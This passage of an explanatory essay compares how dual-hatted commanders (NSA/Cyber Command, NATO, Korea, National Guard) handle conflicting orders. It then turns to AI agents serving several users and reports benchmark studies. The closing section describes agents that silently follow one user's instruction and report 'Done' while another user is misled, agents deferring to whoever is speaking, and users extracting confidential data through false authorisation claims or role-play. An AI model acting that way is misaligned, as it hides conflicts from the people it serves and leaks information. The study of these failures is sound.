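Supporters of the arrangement mainly value its speed. Officials told GAO that staff could take a dispute to one leader instead of building agreement across two chains of command. They also said the two organisations could share equipment and training, and senior staff could see how the other organisation worked. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, as warning that separate leadership would isolate the organisations from each other. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought a premature split could make both slower and less effective.

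In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) told senators that holding both posts let him make decisions "at the speed of war". He is well placed to know, but he also has a personal interest in keeping the arrangement because he would lose one of the posts in a split.

The critics' simplest objection is that the combined job is too big. NSA and Cyber Command officials told GAO that the work could become overwhelming as the command's operations grew. Chesney took this objection seriously, and it is probably the hardest to answer, because no procedure can give a commander more time. The arrangement also means that both organisations can lose their leader at the same time. In April 2025 the Trump administration fired General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts. Lieutenant General William Hartman then led both in an acting capacity for nearly a year. The Senate confirmed Rudd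 in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The vote was 71 to 29, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*.

Another objection to shared leadership, listed by GAO, is that it risks exposing the NSA's hacking tools. Every use of a tool gives the target a chance to discover it, and Cyber Command used the agency's tools heavily. Chesney replied that Cyber Command relied on those tools because it had too few of its own. On his account, the shared head was a response to that dependence, not its cause, though easy access to the NSA's tools may have made the command slower to build its own. A separate head of Cyber Command could still ask to borrow the tools, so a split alone would not remove the risk.

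Officials also complained of tension between the two staffs, because a mission for one can spoil a mission for the other. Chesney's answer is persuasive here too, since two separate bosses would have the same argument over the gang's server. But a shared boss can lead people to suspect his motives. Cyber Command officials had heard that other military commands feared it would get priority when it asked for the NSA's help. Chesney described the opposite suspicion in some circles, that the arrangement favoured the NSA's spying. People outside the commander's office would struggle to check either claim, because they see the requests and the results but not how he weighs competing needs. GAO found a similar but smaller problem with money, as staff could not always follow how the two organisations divided their resources.

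This is thin evidence for such a large decision. GAO sent questionnaires to 25 parts of the Defense Department and received 14 complete answers about the shared leadership. Chesney pointed out that GAO apparently did not ask the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had an obvious stake in the answer. GAO collected opinions about speed and fairness, but did not count how often spying and disruption had conflicted or which had taken priority.

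### What Congress requires before a split

In section 1642 of the defence act for fiscal year 2017, Congress barred the Secretary of Defense from separating the posts until he and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly certified that doing so would not create unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. President Barack Obama, who thought each organisation should have its own leader, drew attention to the prohibition in a signing statement available on GovInfo.

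As enacted, section 1642 also required the department to assess how far Cyber Command depended on the NSA, and to determine whether the following conditions had been met:

- Both organisations have enough infrastructure for their own cyber missions.
- The military has robust systems for planning, deconflicting and carrying out cyber operations.
- Its cyber tools and weapons are good enough to achieve the required effects.
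- It can collect intelligence and prepare the ground for cyber operations.
- It can train people, test its capabilities and rehearse missions.
- The cyber mission force, which then had 133 planned teams, is fully operational.

Most of these conditions concern whether Cyber Command can manage without the NSA's help. Only the one on planning systems deals with conflicts between operations, and it does not specify who decides whether to read the gang's server or wipe it. Even with excellent tools and well-trained teams, Cyber Command could still face the default that worried Chesney.

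The proposal to split the posts has come up several times. According to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*, Donald Trump nearly separated them in the last days of his first term, but military leaders resisted. The Record's *New review will examine NSA and Cyber Command's 'dual hat' structure* reports that the Biden administration then chose Joseph Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to lead a study. General Paul Nakasone, who held both posts at the time, told Congress in 2023 that the study had found substantial benefits in keeping them together. Trump's advisers revived the plan before his second term and informally dropped it in 2025, after senior officials concluded that a split would take too long and cost too much.

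Congress added another obstacle in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists section 1508, which bars the use of funds to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander. According to The Record, this effectively protects the shared leadership. Restrictions in annual defence acts often need renewing, and Congress had not finished the next act by mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

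At his confirmation hearing in January 2026, Rudd called the arrangement effective but promised to review it. In September he began reorganising the NSA into five centres, for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that it was unclear how this would change the agency's relationship with Cyber Command.

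### NATO's supreme commander

Every Supreme Allied Commander Europe since Dwight Eisenhower in 1951 has been American. The same officer also heads US European Command, which runs American military operations in the region. General Alexus Grynkewich of the US Air Force took over both posts in July 2025.

One officer serves as both NATO's supreme commander in Europe and the head of US European Command. In the NATO post, he answers to the Military Committee, senior officers from the member countries, and through it to the North Atlantic Council, where the governments decide by consensus. In the US post, he answers to the Secretary of Defense and the president. Nobody is above both the Council and the president, so the two posts have no common superior.

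Suppose NATO's plan for defending Estonia relies on two American air-defence batteries in Germany, and the Secretary of Defense orders European Command to send them to the Middle East. The United States keeps full command of its own forces, so the general who heads both European Command and NATO's military operations must send them. The North Atlantic Council cannot stop the transfer, but if it finds out in time, it can change the plan or ask another government for replacements.

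An American with both posts can spot this problem early, because he knows the NATO plan and receives Washington's order. He can suggest other batteries, or ask to keep these until replacements arrive. A European supreme commander might not discover the gap until the launchers were already on a ship.

But one commander can also run two operations and tell the allies about only one of them. General Wesley Clark held both posts during NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. The United States planned missions by its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles on a separate, American-only schedule. Benjamin Lambeth's history for the research institute RAND, *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), describes how this confused allied officers when aircraft appeared that were not on their own schedule. In its review of the war, the Pentagon acknowledged that parallel American and NATO command structures had complicated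 planning. Clark knew about both schedules because he held both posts, but this did not help allied radar operators who had seen only one.

In March 2025 NBC News reported that the Pentagon was considering giving up the NATO post. The defence act Congress passed that December restricts the Pentagon's freedom to do so. In February 2026 the allies agreed that European officers would take over more of NATO's senior headquarters, but an American would stay supreme commander, so the main conflict between the two posts remains.

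### Three posts in Korea

The senior American general in South Korea holds three posts. General Xavier Brunson of the US Army took them over in December 2024.

| Post | Main job | Superiors |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations Command | Uphold the 1953 armistice with North Korea and organise help from other countries in a war | The US government, through the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Combined Forces Command | Lead American and South Korean forces in a war | A committee of both countries' senior officers, under both presidents |
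| US Forces Korea | Manage the American troops based in the country | US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii, then the Secretary of Defense |

In 1950 the UN Security Council asked the United States to appoint the commander of United Nations Command, and UN officials do not direct it. The US Secretary of Defense can therefore settle a conflict between that post and the command of US Forces Korea. In Combined Forces Command, the same general also answers to South Korea's government, so both presidents have to agree on how to settle a conflict.

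The general's duties to maintain the armistice and to prepare for war can conflict. In May 2020 North Korean soldiers fired four shots at a South Korean guard post, and the South Koreans fired about thirty rounds back. United Nations Command investigated and concluded that both sides had violated the armistice. General Robert Abrams led both United Nations Command and Combined Forces Command, so he was responsible for judging South Korean soldiers' conduct and for preparing to fight beside them. In this case at least, others could see the finding and object to it, as South Korea's defence ministry did when it publicly expressed regret.

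A dispute about American equipment would be harder for South Korea to win. In 2025 the United States moved Patriot air-defence batteries from South Korea to the Middle East for several months. The general in Korea had to consider how their absence affected the combined defence plan, while his American superiors decided where the batteries were needed. South Korea could protest or fill the gap itself, but it could not order American units to stay.

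The two governments have long planned to give wartime leadership of Combined Forces Command to a South Korean general, with an American as deputy. In November 2025 they agreed to seek certification in 2026 that the future headquarters was fully capable of the job. President Lee Jae-myung's government wants to complete the transfer before his term ends in 2030. After the transfer, the American commander of US Forces Korea would have to tell a South Korean general if US Forces Korea wanted to send away batteries that the war plan needed, whereas today he holds both posts and already knows.

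### Where the reporting rule still works

The reporting rule can still help a dual-hatted commander who receives conflicting orders. The US Navy's articles would not bind an Army or Air Force general, but he could follow the same steps. When the Secretary asks for the batteries in Germany, the general tells him that Estonia's defence relies on them. If the Secretary insists, the general sends them and informs NATO's Military Committee. He may have to keep the destination secret, but telling the allies that the batteries will leave on Monday would still give them time to look for replacements.

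Favouring the later order works less well here. If the Secretary had ordered the batteries to the Middle East first and the Council had then asked for them in Estonia, no American government would let the Council's request prevail just because it came later. The general would have to tell both superiors about the conflict and let the government that owned the batteries decide.

Warning and insistence can't apply to the decision about the gang's server, because Rudd holds both posts. He can't meaningfully warn himself that wiping it would end the NSA's access, or insist over his own objection. An analyst who thinks he chose wrongly can complain up her chain of command, but it leads back to him. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence may not learn that he made a choice unless someone tells them.

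Each organisation has a deputy, and the government could require both deputies to put their case to Rudd in writing before he decides. That might take too long on a Thursday night. A quicker safeguard would be to extend the Austrian duty to tell every superior whose order has changed, so that it also covers choices the commander makes on his own. Under that rule, Rudd could wipe the server on Thursday and tell the Director of National Intelligence on Friday what the NSA had lost.

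## What does a commander do who answers to two governments?

General Rudd runs two organisations for one government, so the president can settle any conflict between his superiors. Some American commanders, called dual-status commanders, have two superiors with nobody above both. Suppose a hurricane floods a coastal state. The governor sends 800 members of the state's National Guard to evacuate nursing homes, and the president sends 300 Army engineers to repair roads. One brigadier general may command both groups, taking orders from the governor for the Guard members and from the president for the engineers.

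### State troops and federal troops

Each state has a National Guard, a mostly part-time force that serves the governor in emergencies and that the president can call into federal service. A member's legal status determines which government commands them and which one pays them.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| State active duty | The governor | The state |
| Title 32 | The governor | The federal government |
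| Title 10 (federal service) | The president | The federal government |

Status also limits what troops may do. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the federal Army or Air Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it, according to a handbook from the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon office that deals with the states' Guards. The act does not cover Guard members under a governor's command. In the flooded state, a Guard member could therefore staff a police checkpoint, but an Army engineer generally could not. If the general passed the governor's order for a checkpoint to the engineers, she might be ordering them to break federal law.

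A Guard member can normally hold only one status at a time, but Congress made an exception for officers in 2003. Section 325 of Title 32, *Relief from National Guard duty when ordered to active duty* (U.S. Code, 2023), lets a Guard officer on federal active duty keep her state duty too if the president authorises it and her governor consents. Section 315, *Detail of regular members of Army and Air Force to duty* (U.S. Code, 2024), lets an officer of the regular Army or Air Force accept a commission in a state's Guard with the president's permission. President Obama delegated both powers to the Secretary of Defense in April 2011.

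Governors came to like the idea of a dual-status commander after Hurricane Katrina. In September 2005, the Bush administration proposed that one general command both the federal troops and the Guard in Louisiana, answering to the president and the governor. Governor Kathleen Blanco refused, and the two forces kept separate commanders. Dave Heineman, then governor of Nebraska, recalled in *Guard's role in disaster response defined more clearly* that some federal officials had wanted to take over the whole response, and that governors thought a dual-status commander was the best alternative. In July 2011, the Council of Governors (2011), ten governors who represent the rest in talks with the Pentagon, reported unanimous support for a model agreement on these commanders. Each governor could still decide whether to sign it.

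That December, Congress stated that a dual-status commander "should be the usual and customary command and control arrangement" when federal forces and the Guard support civil authorities at the same time. The statement appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Command during joint exercises with Federal troops* (2018) and was still there in 2026. But one clause leaves the president, the Secretary of Defense and every governor free to arrange command of their own forces differently, so the statement is closer to strong advice than to a requirement.

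Hurricane Helene in 2024 was the kind of disaster Congress had in mind. According to the Air National Guard, the Secretary of Defense authorised Brigadier General Wes Morrison of the North Carolina Guard to serve as dual-status commander, and the head of US Northern Command appointed him. The state and the federal government both wanted to help the same people, so Morrison had little reason to fear conflicting orders.

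### The model agreement

A state must have a standing agreement with the Pentagon before it can ask for a dual-status commander. The template is the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Agreement*, which has signature lines for the governor and for Leon Panetta, Secretary of Defense from 2011 to 2013. According to the National Guard Bureau's handbook, which cites rules as recent as May 2024, a signed agreement stays in force under a new governor or secretary until someone terminates or supersedes it. The version in force for each state is therefore the one it last signed, which may still be one with Panetta's name on it.

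Under this model, the general belongs to two separate chains of command. She may pass federal orders only to federal troops and state orders only to state troops. When she gives an order, she must make clear whether she is acting in her federal or state capacity and which troops the order concerns, and put this in writing as soon as she can.

This makes it harder to share equipment than in a force with a single commander. If the Guard runs out of trucks at the nursing homes, the general cannot send the engineers' trucks on the governor's authority. The state has to request the help and the federal chain has to approve it before she can give the engineers a federal order to drive there. She can speed this up because she knows how many trucks the Guard needs and how many the engineers can spare. In an emergency she may be able to act before getting approval, because the agreement leaves in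 place the rules that let commanders respond immediately to save lives.

If an order may be illegal, or may create a conflict of interest, the general must not carry it out until she has consulted a military lawyer from each chain. If that doesn't resolve the problem, she tells both chains and asks for guidance. This is much more cautious than the Canadian rule, under which a subordinate who is unsure whether a command is lawful must obey it. One reason may be that a dual-status commander must follow two bodies of law, and a federal lawyer may not know the state's laws.

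Tasking conflicts follow a different procedure. Suppose the governor wants both lanes of the coastal highway on Saturday morning for buses leaving the nursing homes, while the Secretary of Defense wants the engineers to drive bulldozers in along the same highway to reopen a fuel depot. Each order is lawful, and only the general has received both. She should notify both chains of command "at the earliest possible opportunity", and both must help her resolve the conflict.

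Each government should authorise her to share its documents with the other when she thinks it necessary. She can then show the governor why the depot matters, instead of just reporting that the Army wants the road. Classified federal documents remain subject to the Pentagon's rules, so she may sometimes have to describe a conflict without fully explaining it.

While the two governments talk, the general continues the federal mission with the federal forces and the state mission with the state forces. This is sensible when the missions can proceed without interfering with each other, for example if the buses and the bulldozers are in different counties. It doesn't help much on the highway, where continuing both missions would send the two convoys towards each other. The agreement doesn't rank the missions for her, but she could presumably tell the bulldozers to start an hour later if the Secretary's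 order leaves her the choice.

If the conflict persists, the governor or the Secretary may end her dual status. A Guard officer then leaves federal duty and serves only the governor, while a regular officer leaves state duty and serves only the president. The other government needs a new commander for its troops, perhaps in the middle of a flood. Ending the whole agreement takes 30 days' notice, but either side can withdraw its consent to a particular commander at any time. Both governments therefore have a reason to compromise over a highway, although a governor who cares less about the joint command could threaten to withdraw consent to get his way.

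### Neither government wins by speaking later

The first step resembles the reporting rule, because the person who has both orders must report the conflict. But under article 1024, the officer who gave the first order learns of the conflict only after the officer who gave the later one has decided. A dual-status commander tells both superiors before either decides, and it doesn't matter whether the governor or the Secretary gave the later order.

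A rule that the later order prevails would make little sense between two governments, because the governor could override the Secretary's order for the highway by repeating his own five minutes later. In the Navy, two officers who did this to a boat would soon have to answer to their captain, but the governor and the president have no common superior. A court may decide whether one of them has acted illegally, but it usually won't decide whether the buses or the bulldozers should get priority.

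The drawback is that the agreement may never produce a decision. Under the reporting rule, a subordinate gets an answer within minutes if the later officer is there, even if the answer is wrong. The governments accept the risk of deadlock because each supplied its own troops and can withdraw them. Withdrawal would not help Petty Officer Diaz, because her two superiors could not divide the boat between them.

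### Oklahoma and the vaccination order

Two governments can also give opposite orders about the same soldiers. In August 2021 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered all members of the armed forces, including the National Guard, to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, asked him to exempt the state's Guard. On 10 November Stitt replaced his adjutant general, the officer who runs the Guard for the governor, with Brigadier General Thomas Mancino. The next day Mancino announced that no member of the Oklahoma Guard would have to take the vaccine and that the state would not punish anyone who refused it.

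Mancino was not a dual-status commander. He reasoned, coherently, that the governor was his commander unless the president called the Guard into federal service, and he accepted that members on federal orders would have to comply with the Pentagon. The Pentagon replied that vaccination was a condition of readiness for federal service, and that members had to meet federal standards both before and after the president called them up.

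Austin refused the exemption. On 30 November he ordered the services to withhold federal training pay from Guard members who refused the vaccine, and warned that they could also lose their place in the Guard. Mancino told his troops that his policy could not protect them from federal action that might end their careers. He told them about both orders and the possible consequences of each, which is more than the Canadian version of the reporting rule would have required of him.

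Oklahoma sued in December and asked a federal judge, Stephen Friot, to block the order while the case continued. He refused on 28 December, reasoning that Congress meant Guard members to meet federal military standards even while serving under a governor. In July 2022 the Army began barring unvaccinated Guard soldiers from federally funded training. Congress then made the dispute largely moot by requiring the Pentagon to drop the mandate, and Austin rescinded it in January 2023.

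The Pentagon won the first court ruling, but that did not settle the law for every state. In June 2023 a federal appeals court disagreed in a similar case from Texas, holding that the Constitution leaves the punishment of Guard members to the states while they are not in federal service. Under that ruling, Mancino's reading of his position looks stronger than it did in Friot's court.

The model agreement's procedure would not have solved the Oklahoma dispute. Mancino could have notified both governments, but they already knew about the conflict because they had created it in public. The two governments also could not have carried on with their own forces in the meantime, because the same soldiers trained for both and could not be vaccinated for only one. The federal government prevailed for a time mainly because it paid for the training. Governors control who commands the Guard at home, but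 few could replace federal funding for long.

### The Guard deployments of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Donald Trump sent troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration arrests, over the objections of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. According to NGAUS, a National Guard association, this was the first time since the 1960s that the federal government had activated Guard members without a governor's consent. About 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines served under a single federal headquarters, Task Force 51 (U.S. Northern Command, *Update to DoD Federal Protection Mission*, 2025). When the Pentagon activated more Guard members a week later, they came under the same headquarters (U.S. Northern Command, *USNORTHCOM statement on additional military personnel in Los Angeles area*, 2025).

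The Los Angeles operation therefore had no dual-status commander. The Pentagon did not publicly explain why, but the law probably ruled one out. Section 325 requires the governor's consent, and Newsom was suing to get his troops back. Once the president had called them into federal service, the operation also had no state troops for a second chain of command to direct, so Congress's statement about the usual arrangement did not apply.

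Federal control gave each soldier one chain of command, but it took soldiers away from the governor's own work. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), a party to the dispute, complained that the Los Angeles deployment had taken eight of the Guard's 14 firefighting teams as fires broke out across the state. It cited an Associated Press report that the military commander of the operation had asked Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to return 200 troops to firefighting. Hegseth released about 150 on 1 July. The commander knew the diversion was hurting the state, but he could only ask his own superior to change it.

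Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, had even less time to bargain. On 27 September the administration asked her to mobilise the Oregon Guard under state command and gave her 12 hours before it would take control itself, according to the *Backgrounder*, a timeline by States United, a legal group that supports the states. She replied that the Guard wasn't needed. The next day Hegseth ordered 200 Oregon Guard members into federal service. When a judge blocked the deployment, the administration tried to send already federalised Guard members from California and Texas instead.

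The courts eventually decided most of these disputes against the president. On 23 December the Supreme Court declined to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois while the case continued. The majority found that the government had not shown that the law allowed him to federalise the Guard there to protect federal staff and property (Rose, *Fatal ICE shooting could result in another messy battle for control*, 2026). By early January the federalised troops in Portland, Chicago and Los Angeles were preparing to go home (Jefferson Public Radio, *Hundreds of federalized National Guard members demobilized in Oregon, Illinois and California*, 2026). A judge can return troops to a governor, but Oregon's troops had by then spent more than 100 days on federal orders.

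A dual-status commander was also unnecessary where governors agreed with the president. Tennessee's governor supported the deployment to Memphis, and the Guard there stayed under his command. A dual-status commander is useful when both governments have troops on the same mission and trust each other enough to share an officer. Lawfare's *Section 502(f) Is Not a Blank Check* includes a tracker of domestic deployments, which shows federal authorities increasingly bypassing or overriding states' consent in 2025. *The Dual Mission*, an opinion piece on Military.com, urges using dual-status commanders more often. That could help with disasters, but it offers little to a governor who opposes the whole operation.

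Washington, D.C. is unusual because it has no governor and the president commands its Guard. According to NGAUS, Guard members from willing states began joining his task force there in August 2025, in a mission run under Title 32. NGAUS mentions a dual-status command in the capital only as a future option. By June 2026, more than 4,800 Guard members were patrolling the city. NPR's *In a first since Trump deployed the guard to D.C* (2026) reported that four states with Democratic governors then sent troops for the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. All four governors' offices said their troops were there to help with the crowds, not to enforce the law, but the task force included them in its published figures.

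Kentucky had sent one Guard member. A spokeswoman for its governor told NPR that the federal government had diverted that person to the task force "without the knowledge or consent" of the governor or the Kentucky Guard. The task force would not discuss specific orders, so only Kentucky's account is public. If it is accurate, a later order displaced the member's earlier one, and nobody told the superior who gave the first. Kentucky asked for the member's return to the original assignment and said it would otherwise recall him or her. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, made a similar threat about her state's troops (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Michigan governor threatens to pull troops from D.C.*). Without a shared commander, a governor may have to learn from a list that her troops have been reassigned, and her main remedy is to recall them.

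### Pristina airfield, June 1999

A government in a coalition can also pull its troops out of an operation, or refuse a single order. In June 1999, after NATO's air war, an allied force under the British general Mike Jackson prepared to enter Kosovo. His NATO superior was the supreme commander, General Clark. About 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and reached the airfield at Pristina, the capital, before Jackson's troops. Russia wanted a peacekeeping role independent of NATO, and Clark feared that the Russians would fly in thousands more troops and take control of part of the province.

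On 13 June Clark ordered Jackson to block the runways. Jackson thought this might start a fight with Russia over a small force that was cut off and short of supplies. In his memoir *Soldier* (2007), he recalled telling Clark that he would not start a third world war for him. Clark, who gave his own account in *Waging Modern War* (2001), believed he had the authority to give the order and the support of NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana. Jackson disputed Clark's authority.

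Jackson telephoned General Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, who sided with him and spoke to Clark directly. Clark called General Hugh Shelton, America's most senior officer, and found that Guthrie had already spoken to Shelton. The British government would not let its troops block the runways, and Washington did not press it to, so Clark gave up the plan.

Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria meanwhile refused to let Russian transport aircraft cross their airspace, so the reinforcements never came. The Russian soldiers at the airfield ran short of food and water, and the British gave them some. On 18 June Russia and the United States agreed in Helsinki on how Russian troops would join the peacekeeping force.

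Jackson was probably right about the risk, but the peaceful outcome also depended on three governments closing their airspace. If they had let the aircraft through, Clark's order might now look like the last chance to avoid a partition of Kosovo.

### The national veto

Because NATO's members keep full command of their forces, a government can tell its troops not to carry out a particular NATO order, even one from the officer commanding them in the operation. Soldiers often call this veto a red card. The senior officer of a national contingent usually holds it and consults his government before using it if there is time. Jackson commanded the whole allied force, not just its British contingent, but he turned to London in much the same way.

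If article 1024 had bound Jackson, he would have had to block the runways once Clark insisted over his objection, and report to London afterwards. If the Russians had started shooting, that report would have come too late. The veto lets the government that supplied the troops decide before an order is carried out, regardless of which order came last. Unlike the governor and the Secretary in the model agreement, that government can get its way without ending the shared command.

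This protects soldiers from risks that their own government has not accepted, and it probably makes governments more willing to lend them. But it leaves a coalition commander less certain of his forces, because he may discover on the morning of an operation that a battalion is not available. Restrictions declared in advance only partly solve this problem, because governments can't declare them for situations they don't foresee, such as the arrival of Russian troops at Pristina airfield.

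A government's veto also covers only its own troops. London could keep British soldiers off the runways, but it could not have stopped Clark from sending American helicopters if Washington had agreed. If two governments want opposite things from a joint force, each can withhold its own troops but cannot make the other's obey.

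## What do AI agents do when two users give conflicting instructions?

General Jackson knew that the order to block the runways came from Clark and the objection to it came from London. An AI agent that serves several people may have much less information about who sent each instruction, because the software usually passes it all their messages under the same label.

Suppose a small company has a shared AI agent that takes instructions from several people on one team. Ana, who runs finance, tells it to leave the price list unchanged until the auditors have seen it. An hour later Ben, who runs sales, tells it to put in the new prices by noon. If the agent updates the list and replies "Done", Ben is satisfied, but Ana goes to meet the auditors believing that the prices haven't changed.

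An agent detects this conflict by recognising that it cannot follow both instructions, resolves it by choosing what to do about the price list, and discloses it by telling Ana, Ben or both that their instructions conflict. Petty Officer Diaz easily detected her conflict, and the reporting rule made her disclose it before the operations officer resolved it. But an agent can detect a conflict and even resolve it correctly without telling anyone.

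### Several people in one role

A chat model reads a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The system role is for instructions from whoever set up the service, the user role is for what the person typed, and the assistant role is for the model's replies. These roles are enough when one person chats with one model. When Ana and Ben share an agent, the software typically writes their names into the text of a single user message, as in "Ana: leave the prices alone; Ben: update the prices". In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no separate roles for different people in any of the interfaces they tested.

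Training is also designed for one user. In the usual first stage, developers collect conversations with a good reply to each, and adjust the model to make that reply more probable given the conversation. Each conversation has only one reply to learn from, even if several people took part.

In a later stage, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns a reward *r* by maximising log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here y⁺ is the reply people preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ turns the difference between their rewards into a probability. The reward for a reply is a single number, so if Ben would give "Done" nine out of ten and Ana would give it one, the reward can't record their disagreement.

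Yang and colleagues propose giving each user *i* a separate utility Uᵢ, which measures how well an action serves that person. The agent picks the action that maximises the weighted sum Σ wᵢUᵢ, subject to fixed rules about privacy and precedence. The weights wᵢ come from outside the model, so somebody at the company still has to decide whether Ana or Ben controls the price list.

### What developers' rules cover

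Developers mostly rank instructions by role. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank the output of tools such as a web search. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. This ranking would stop Ben from overriding a policy the company had written into the system message, but it would not stop him from overriding Ana's instructions, because they are both users.

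Under the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. That is sensible when one person changes her mind, though even then the right reading can be unclear. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes a common dilemma in which a user gives a standing instruction early in a long conversation and later contradicts it. If an agent applied the rule literally to two colleagues, Ben's instruction would replace Ana's even though she has not changed her mind. A later order also replaces an earlier one under the reporting rule, but here it would happen without the warning or the report.

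The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 addresses the problem more directly. It allows for several users at once and lets the operator, the business that deploys the model, tell Claude how to prioritise them. For example, one user might have authority over a project's design and another over its resources. Armed forces divide authority by subject in a similar way, and in both cases people can disagree about which subject an instruction falls under. Ana could say the price list is a financial record, while Ben could say it is a sales document. Unless the operator has anticipated the question, Claude has to use its own judgement.

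### Does the later instruction win in practice?

Published rules don't guarantee how a model will behave, so Laddha and colleagues tested which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction reached the model. In one scenario, the instructions asked for different ways of capitalising the names in a data file, so no reply could satisfy more than one. A program then checked which one the model had obeyed. They ran 14 open-weight models, most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which gave 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting and nearly 1.9 million scored replies.

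The conflicting instructions came from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool and the agent's saved notes, rather than from several colleagues. The closest case to Ana and Ben's was a conflict between a user's instruction and a saved note, because both reached the model in the user role. When both were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they came in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%, and more replies followed the later one in 16 of the 26 combinations.

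If the same pattern holds for two people, what happens to the price list could depend on how a programmer formats the requests, not on who is responsible for prices. Merging both requests into one message would favour Ana, who wrote first, and sending them separately would more often favour Ben.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for a single message: models were more likely to satisfy a requirement when it came later in the prompt. Its prompts were long requests for emails, stories and plans, with many requirements each, while most of Laddha and colleagues' instructions were single lines about software tasks. The two teams also tested different models. These results suggest that order matters a good deal, but that whether earlier or later instructions have the advantage depends on the model and the task.

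Explicit ranking helps only partly. Laddha and colleagues also numbered the instructions by priority and told the models that lower numbers take precedence. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the ranking 95% of the time with reasoning on, up from 76% with reasoning off. But when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures, no model followed the ranking 95% of the time, even with only two priority levels.

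An agent may also favour whoever is talking to it. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) studied agents that represent one person in dealings with an outsider, such as a car seller's agent that tells a buyer the lowest price the seller would accept. They trace such failures to a habit of deferring to the current speaker, which models learn from training on human ratings. Their results don't measure Ana's problem, because a car buyer is not a second boss, but the same habit would favour Ben at eleven o'clock just because he is the one in the chat.

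### Muses-Bench

Muses-Bench is the most direct test of an agent with several bosses. Yang and colleagues first published it in April 2026, and a later revision covers 26 models. Its three parts test how well agents follow instructions from several users, guard confidential information, and arrange meetings.

The instruction part uses invented employees, each with an authority level from 1 to 10. Chief executives have 9 or 10, vice-presidents 8, managers 6, senior staff 4, junior staff 2 and interns 1. In one example, the chief executive orders a halt to work on a new model and asks for a company-wide announcement. An engineer asks the agent to continue the work and post updates on his personal blog. The agent must list the requests it accepts and those it refuses. The correct list depends on the authority levels and on a stated company goal.

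They score the list with F1, which is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number the model accepted and the number it should have accepted. If a model should accept three requests and accepts those three plus one more, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or about 86%. A model therefore loses marks both for obeying the engineer and for ignoring a harmless request it could also have carried out.

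Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 on this task, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, well below the older GPT-5.1's 94.5, mainly because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have accepted.

A separate task tests whether the model carries out the right instructions. Each user sets requirements that a program can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words, and the prompt tells the model to follow the user with higher authority when requirements conflict. Accuracy is the share of requirements that the response meets.

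| Model | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 62 |

Conflict between users may not fully explain these falls. In one check, Yang and colleagues removed everyone except the users with the highest authority from the conflicting scenarios and gave the model each remaining user's request alone. If the conflict had caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. It rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o mini, both fairly weak models, but it hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So for some stronger models, the requirements in the conflicting scenarios may have been harder to meet. The check did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3, so we don't know how much of their decline comes from the conflict.

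Another test resembles the military distinction between rank and post. Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title, and told the model that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models obeyed the stated authority about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it partly relied on the titles. An agent with this tendency might favour a visiting vice-president over the analyst who is responsible for the price list.

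### Keeping secrets and keeping track of people

An agent that tells Ben about Ana's instruction has to know how much of it he may see. The confidentiality part of Muses-Bench tests a similar problem. The model controls access to a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Other users try to get the information by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or using role-play. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn no restricted information, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

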